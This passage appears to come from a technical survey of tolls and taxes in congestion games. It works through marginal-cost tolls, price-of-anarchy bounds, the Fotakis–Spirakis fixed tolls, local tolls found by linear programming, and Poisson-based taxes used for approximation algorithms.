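The tolls also remove all the inefficient equilibria of this network. If fewer than two players use s-u-t, at least three use v→t, where delay plus toll is then at least 5. Any player on the middle route would do better to switch to u→t, where delay plus toll is 4. By symmetry, a player would also leave the middle route if fewer than two players use s-v-t. An equilibrium that uses the middle route would therefore need at least two players on each outer route, which leaves nobody for the middle one. An uneven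 split between the outer routes isn't an equilibrium either, because a player on the busier one would switch to the middle route.

Each player pays a toll of 1 in the optimal state, so the planner collects 4. The total delay excludes this money because the planner can refund it to the players, as *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games* (Fotakis and Spirakis, 2008) notes. The refund must not depend on a player's route, or it would change the incentives again.

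If the toll revenue is not returned to the players, the tolls may not help them. On Pigou's two roads, with delays x and 1, the marginal-cost toll moves half the traffic to the constant road. Players who stay on the other road have a delay of 1/2 and pay a toll of 1/2, so everyone's cost is still 1. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a result by Cole and colleagues that, when tolls count as a cost, marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement in any game with affine delays and infinitely many players.

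### The convex programme for infinitely many players

Pigou proposed such charges in 1920. According to Meir and Parkes in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?*, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed in 1956 that the charges make every equilibrium optimal when there are infinitely many tiny players.

To prove this, suppose that each resource's total delay x·d(x) is convex and differentiable. The planner minimises the sum of these total delays over all ways of dividing the traffic among the strategies. This is a convex programme, so if no small shift of traffic can reduce the sum, the loads are a global minimum.

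Adding a little traffic to a resource with load x raises its total delay at the rate

d(x) + x·d′(x).

Loads are therefore optimal exactly when every strategy in use has the smallest sum of these rates among the strategies available to the same players. Otherwise, moving a little traffic to a strategy with a smaller sum would lower the total delay. Players who pay the toll x·d′(x) are in equilibrium under the same condition, so the equilibria of the tolled game are exactly the optimal states.

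Paccagnan and Gairing mention the Frank–Wolfe algorithm as a common way to solve this programme. The algorithm repeatedly computes the shortest routes at the current rates and moves some of the traffic onto them.

*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) relies on the same equality between potential and total delay, and assumes that the toll never falls with load. Weak convexity doesn't guarantee this. For example, with finitely many players and a delay of 1 − 1/i at load i, the tolls at loads 1 to 4 are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The toll falls after load 2, although delay plus toll never falls.

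For the road-traffic delay formula αx⁴ + β, the toll is 4αx⁴, which is four times the delay due to congestion. If traffic adds five minutes to a journey, each driver should pay a toll equivalent to twenty minutes of travel time.

A planner who can't vary the toll with the load could fix it at x·d′(x) for the optimal load, but that load depends on the amount of traffic. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* studies when fixed tolls can be right for every amount of traffic. Such tolls exist for the road-traffic formula αx⁴ + β, where β is the road's travel time when empty. If the planner subsidises each road by 4β/5, delay minus subsidy is αx⁴ + β/5, which is one fifth of the marginal cost 5αx⁴ + β. Since this holds on every road, drivers compare routes as they would with marginal-cost tolls, whatever the amount of traffic.

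Drivers may also value time and money differently. If all drivers give the toll s times its proper weight, and delays are affine, Meir and Parkes report that the ratio of equilibrium to optimum is at most

- 4/((1 + s)(3 − s)) for s ≤ 1;
- (1 + s)²/(4s) for s ≥ 1.

At s = 0 this is the untolled bound of 4/3. The bound falls to 16/15 if drivers care half as much about the toll as they should, and to 9/8 if they care twice as much. When sensitivities differ between drivers, marginal-cost tolls no longer work in general, but Fotakis and Spirakis describe earlier proofs that suitable fixed tolls exist and that a linear programme can find them.

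*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) considers players who value destinations differently, such as drivers choosing between charging stations. The planner maximises the value of the destinations reached minus the total delay. If the product of load and delay is convex on every resource, the problem is again convex. Marginal-cost tolls, plus an additional price on each resource at capacity, make the optimum an equilibrium.

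### Why finitely many players are harder

With finitely many players, marginal-cost tolls still make every optimal state an equilibrium. Meir and Parkes credit this result to Sandholm (2007) and note that several later papers on tolls overlooked it. However, every local minimum of the total delay also becomes an equilibrium, including those far from optimal.

The tolls can even create a bad equilibrium in a game that had none. Consider again the two jobs and two machines, where each machine has delay 10i and a job on the wrong machine needs a converter with delay 19. If both jobs use their converters, each has a delay of 29. Without tolls, either job could reduce its delay to 20 by moving to the other machine and sharing it, and the only equilibrium is the optimum, with total delay 20. With tolls, a job that moved would face a delay of 20 plus a toll of 10, which is more than 29, so the state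 with total delay 58 becomes an equilibrium. It would stop being one if the jobs paid less than 90% of the toll, since the delay plus toll from sharing would then be less than 29.

The example is relevant to *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021), which studies whether outcomes always improve as players give more weight to the social cost. The outcome at the worst equilibrium does not always improve.

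A converter delay of 20 raises the ratio to 60/20 = 3. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) proves that this is the worst possible ratio for affine delays with marginal-cost tolls, compared with 5/2 without tolls.

With marginal-cost tolls and delays a·i + b, where a and b are nonnegative, the total delay at every equilibrium is at most three times the minimum.

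**Proof.** Let z be a resource's load at the equilibrium and y its load in an optimal state. Delay plus toll at load i is a(2i − 1) + b. If each player considers switching to their optimal strategy, the equilibrium conditions add up to

sum of z·(a(2z − 1) + b) ≤ sum of y·(a(2z + 1) + b).

Subtracting a(z² − z) from both sides for every resource leaves the equilibrium's total delay on the left:

equilibrium total ≤ sum of [a·(2yz + y + z − z²) + b·y].

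It remains to show that 2yz + y + z − z² ≤ 3y² for nonnegative integers, or equivalently that 3y² + z² − 2yz − y − z ≥ 0. For y = 0 the left side is z(z − 1), and for y = 1 it is (z − 1)(z − 2). Neither is negative for an integer z. For y ≥ 2, it is at least 2y² − 2y − 1/4, which is positive. ∎

Marginal-cost tolls raise the worst-case ratio of equilibrium to optimal total delay from 9.58 to 13 for quadratic delays, and from 268 to 391 for polynomial delays of degree four. The tolls therefore make the best equilibrium optimal but weaken the guarantee for the worst one.

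In the three-player game with ratio 5/2, the tolls make the bad equilibrium more stable. When all players use their long strategies, a player who switches to the short one still has a delay of 5. With tolls, delay plus toll is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 for the long strategy and 5 + 3 = 8 for the short one, so each player strictly prefers the long strategy.

Meir and Parkes prove that, on a fixed network, every equilibrium with marginal-cost tolls approaches the optimum as the number of players grows, provided each player's effect on the delays shrinks as players are added. This is consistent with the ratio of 3, because the worst-case games have only one or two players on each resource, however many players there are in total.

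### Fixed tolls in symmetric networks

Fotakis and Spirakis write that marginal-cost tolls, meaning fixed tolls of x·d′(x) computed at the optimal load, can fail to make the optimum an equilibrium when there are finitely many players. Suppose two players choose between links with delays 5i and 12i at load i. The optimum puts one player on each link, for a total delay of 17. The fixed tolls are 5 and 12, so the player on the second link has a cost of 12 + 12 = 24 and prefers to share the first, at 10 + 5 = 15. The toll (i−1)·(d(i) − d(i−1)) removes this incentive to switch. A player alone on a link is charged no toll, so the player on the second link has a cost of 12, and sharing the first would still cost 15.

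For symmetric networks, Fotakis and Spirakis construct better fixed tolls, which work for any nonnegative, nondecreasing delays:

1. Start with an optimal flow that contains no cycles.
2. Using only arcs that carry flow, label each node with the largest delay of any path to it from s.
3. On each of these arcs, charge the difference between the labels of its two ends minus the arc's delay.
4. On every unused arc, charge so much that nobody will take it.

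The label differences along a route telescope, so every route made of arcs in use has a total delay plus toll equal to the label of t. A player who switches can only add load to the new route, so the optimal state is an equilibrium. Given the optimal flow, the tolls take linear time to compute.

In the four-player network, the labels of s, u, v and t are 0, 2, 4 and 6. The tolls on the four outer arcs are zero, and the prohibitive toll on u→v in effect closes the middle link. The players return to the optimum without paying anything, whereas marginal-cost tolls would charge each of them 1.

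If the network is series-parallel and the delays are strictly increasing, no other loads are possible at equilibrium with these tolls. Suppose an equilibrium has different loads. Take the smallest piece of the network that contains both overused and underused arcs, so that none of its parts contains both. A part with overused arcs carries too many players and a part with underused arcs carries too few, so these parts must be in parallel. Some player in the overfull part pays more than the balanced price. The other part has a path on which every arc is underused, and this path costs at most the balanced price even after one more player joins, so the player would switch, which contradicts the equilibrium.

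If delays are not strictly increasing, ties can make a suboptimal state an equilibrium too. Suppose two players choose between links with delays i and 2, and the construction puts a toll of 1 on the first link. The optimal state, with one player on each link, is then an equilibrium, but so is the state with both players on the second link, where each player's delay plus toll is 2 and would still be 2 after switching. With a toll of 1/2, only the optimal state is an equilibrium.

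Outside series-parallel networks, the tolls can leave bad equilibria even when delays are strictly increasing. Fotakis and Spirakis give a four-player network with linear delays in which the optimum has a total delay of 92 and another equilibrium has 104. The Waterloo thesis *Tolls For Atomic Congestion Games* shows that tolls from the model with infinitely many players also make a chosen flow the unique equilibrium on series-parallel networks. It extends this to laminar matroid games, in which each player can take only a limited number of resources from each of certain groups, and any two groups are either nested or disjoint.

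If players have different strategy sets, there may be no tolls that make every equilibrium optimal. Fotakis and Spirakis cite Caragiannis and colleagues' game with linear delays, in which the worst equilibrium is at least 1.2 times the optimum under any fixed tolls. When players differ in their sensitivity to money, the taxes studied in *On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games* can make some equilibrium optimal if all players start at the same node, but even on parallel links there may be no taxes that make every equilibrium optimal.

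### Tolls that use only local information

A toll is local if it depends only on the resource's own delay function. Marginal-cost tolls are local, but Fotakis and Spirakis's tolls are not, because they use node labels that depend on the whole network. A planner with local tolls can add or close a road without recalculating the tolls elsewhere.

Paccagnan and colleagues find the best local tolls by linear programming. Let f(i) be delay plus toll at load i. Suppose that f never falls, and that for all whole numbers y and z from 0 up,

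ρ·z·d(z) ≤ y·d(y) + z·f(z) − y·f(z+1).

At an equilibrium with loads z, the sum of z·f(z) over all resources is at most the sum of y·f(z+1), where y are the optimal loads. Adding the inequality over all resources therefore shows that the equilibrium's total delay is at most 1/ρ times the minimum. The inequality is linear in ρ and the values of f, so we can use a linear programme to find the f with the largest ρ. For polynomial delays, it's enough to find one toll for each power of i and add these tolls using the same coefficients as in the delays.

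The table compares the worst ratios for polynomials of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients.

| Degree p | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Best local toll | Tolls using the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

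For quadratic delays a·i² + b·i + c, the best fixed local toll is just 3a. It lowers the worst-case ratio of total delay at equilibrium to the minimum total delay from 9.58 to 16/3.

For affine delays, local tolls cannot guarantee a ratio below 2.012. When all machines are identical and each job picks one from its own list, any local toll is the same function on every machine. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that an example with ratio 2.012, known from work on games without tolls, keeps both its equilibrium and its optimum under any such toll.

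### Taxes for games whose optimum is hard to find

Fotakis and Spirakis's method starts from an optimal flow. When finding the optimum is NP-hard, Paccagnan and Gairing start from an easier problem. They let each player split over several strategies, so that a resource has a fractional planned load v, and replace its total delay by

Q(v) = E[P·d(P)],

where P is a Poisson variable with mean v. Minimising the sum of Q over all resources is a convex programme if the delays are weakly convex. For d(i) = i, Q(v) is v² + v. The extra term v accounts for the overlaps that occur when players fail to coordinate.

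The planned loads determine the taxes. Let f(i) again be the delay plus tax at load i. The taxes are chosen so that, for i = 0, 1, 2, …,

i·d(i) − i·f(i) + v·f(i+1) = Q(v).

Setting i = 0 gives f(1) = Q(v)/v, and each value of f then determines the next. If v is zero, there is no tax. For d(i) = i, the solution is f(i) = i + v, so the tax is the planned load v. For affine delays a·i + b, the tax is a·v. This has the same form as the marginal-cost toll a·x for infinitely many players, but the loads come from a different programme.

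**Claim.** Suppose Q(y) ≤ ρ·y·d(y) for every resource and every whole number y. Then every equilibrium of the taxed game has total delay at most ρ times the minimum.

**Proof.** Let x be the loads at an equilibrium. A player who switches to another strategy pays at most f(x+1) on each of its resources, because f never falls. Averaging over the strategies in each player's planned split and adding up over the players gives

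sum of x·f(x) ≤ sum of v·f(x+1).

By the equation for the taxes, x·d(x) = Q(v) + x·f(x) − v·f(x+1) on each resource. The equilibrium's total delay is therefore at most the sum of Q(v). The loads y of an optimal state are also feasible in the convex programme, so the sum of Q(v) is at most the sum of Q(y), which is at most ρ times the minimum. ∎

The smallest such ρ is the Poisson factor from the hardness result, which is at most 2 for affine delays.

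In the three-player game, the programme assigns a load of 1 to every resource, so each resource has a tax of 1. Long strategies use three resources and short ones use two, so a long strategy incurs 1 more in tax. Without taxes, a long strategy is at best as good as the short one, so with taxes it is always worse. The only remaining equilibrium is the optimum.

### From taxes to an approximation algorithm

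The taxes can also help a planner who controls the players directly. An equilibrium of the taxed game has total delay within a factor of ρ of the minimum, so the planner would only need to compute one. Pure equilibria can be hard to find, but the proof above, like the proof of the 5/2 bound, also works for averages over random states.

Paccagnan and Gairing therefore use a correlated equilibrium. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which no player expects to gain by deviating even after hearing the mediator's recommendation. The algorithm has four steps:

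1. Solve the convex programme to sufficient accuracy.
2. Compute the taxes from the planned loads.
3. Compute a correlated equilibrium of the taxed game. An algorithm by Jiang and Leyton-Brown does this in polynomial time and gives positive probability to only polynomially many states.
4. Calculate the total delay of each of these states and choose the best.

The best state is at least as good as the average, so its total delay is at most ρ + ε times the minimum, for any ε > 0. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below ρ for general congestion games. A planner who can only set taxes can therefore guarantee the same worst-case ratio, up to ε, as a polynomial-time algorithm with full control over the players.

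Instead of steps 3 and 4, the planner can simulate players who repeatedly adjust their choices with a no-regret learning rule. Under such a rule, a player's average cost approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. After polynomially many rounds, the planner keeps the best state reached. This also works in networks with too many routes to list, because some no-regret rules only need to find shortest paths.

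For affine delays, these taxes guarantee a factor of 2, less than 1% better than the 2.012 that the best local tolls guarantee. A planner who can't collect information about the whole network therefore loses little in the worst case.

### Changing the delays instead of charging money

A coordination mechanism changes the delays, for example by lowering a speed limit. Unlike a toll, the added delay cannot be refunded. In the four-player network, a large delay on the middle link leads the players to the optimum without slowing anyone down, because nobody uses the link. But the same change is harmful with only two players, who should both take the middle route for a total delay of 8. Without that route, their total is 10.

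*Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) studies planners with a possibly wrong prediction of demand. For polynomial delays of degree p, the planner chooses a confidence level k between 1 and p + 1. If the prediction is correct, some equilibrium has a total delay of at most (p + 1)/k times the original minimum. However wrong the prediction is, some equilibrium is within a factor of k(p + 1) of that minimum. For degree four, choosing k = 1 guarantees a factor of 5 in both cases, while k = 5 guarantees the optimum if the prediction is correct and a factor of 25 otherwise.

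These guarantees are for the best equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that, in general games, a mechanism that makes *every* equilibrium optimal when the prediction is correct has no finite bound when the prediction is wrong. Parallel links with infinitely many players are an exception. For them, another mechanism from 2026 makes every equilibrium optimal when the prediction is correct and stays within a factor of p + 1 of the optimum for any demand.

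In general games with infinitely many players, if a mechanism attains the optimum for the predicted demand, an arbitrarily small error in that prediction can return the ratio to what it would be without any intervention. In networks with a single origin and destination, some mechanisms avoid this sudden loss.
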